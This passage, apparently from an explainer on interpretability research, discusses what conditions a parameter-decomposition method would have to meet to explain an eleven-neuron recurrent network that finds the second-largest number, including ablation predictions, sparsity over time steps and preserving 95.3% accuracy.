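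The account would also have to be shorter than the weights. Specifying a rank-one component of this table takes 27 numbers, so seven components take 189, which is more than the table's 187 weights. Splitting the weights would simplify the account only if the components had a regular form, like the sets of neurons and three numbers that describe the hundred-function network.

The components would also have to be needed at different times. In the hundred-function network, few inputs are active at once, but the second-largest network usually receives ten nonzero numbers. Sparsity would have to come from something else, such as the time since the largest number arrived, which has only one value at each step. There might be a component for each of these gaps, or one that is needed only when a new largest number appears. The network uses the same weights at all ten steps, so causal importance would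 have to be calculated separately for each step, as Goodfire's method does for each position in a text. If every component were needed at every step, like the single readout block in the hundred-function network, this method couldn't divide the group.

Suppose one component is needed only when the largest number arrived four steps earlier. At all other steps, weakening it by any amount, alone or together with other unneeded components, should leave the ten final scores almost unchanged. Removing it when the gap is four steps should cause errors, and the account should let us predict which position the network outputs instead.

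The components should also predict what happens when we remove a whole neuron, which may be part of several components. In the four-neuron example, the six components predict every effect of zeroing neuron 1, including the false readings for D and E. A correct split of the eleven neurons would explain why nearly every ablation hurts performance, by predicting which sequences the network gets wrong after each one.

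Any weights left over after adding up the components must be small compared with the leads that decide the answer. Some of these leads are narrow, and a small error can grow over ten steps. So if we replaced the trained weights with the sum of the components, accuracy should stay at 95.3%, with mistakes on the same sequences. If the mistakes moved to other sequences, the leftover weights would be contributing to behavior that the components were supposed to explain.

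Meeting all these conditions would still not satisfy ARC's standard, because the methods learn causal importance from sample inputs, whereas a mechanistic estimate would require deducing from the weights when each component is needed. The reanalysis of the hundred-function network also suggests training new networks on altered versions of the task, to check that the components reflect finding the second-largest number rather than an accident of the training data.

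Nobody seems to have published an attempt to split the eleven neurons this way. The main tests of parameter decomposition have used small language models and toy networks without recurrence. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to try these methods on their own network, where they know most of the mechanism. The recurrent dial suggested earlier would be a useful next trial, because the same weights would act at every step.
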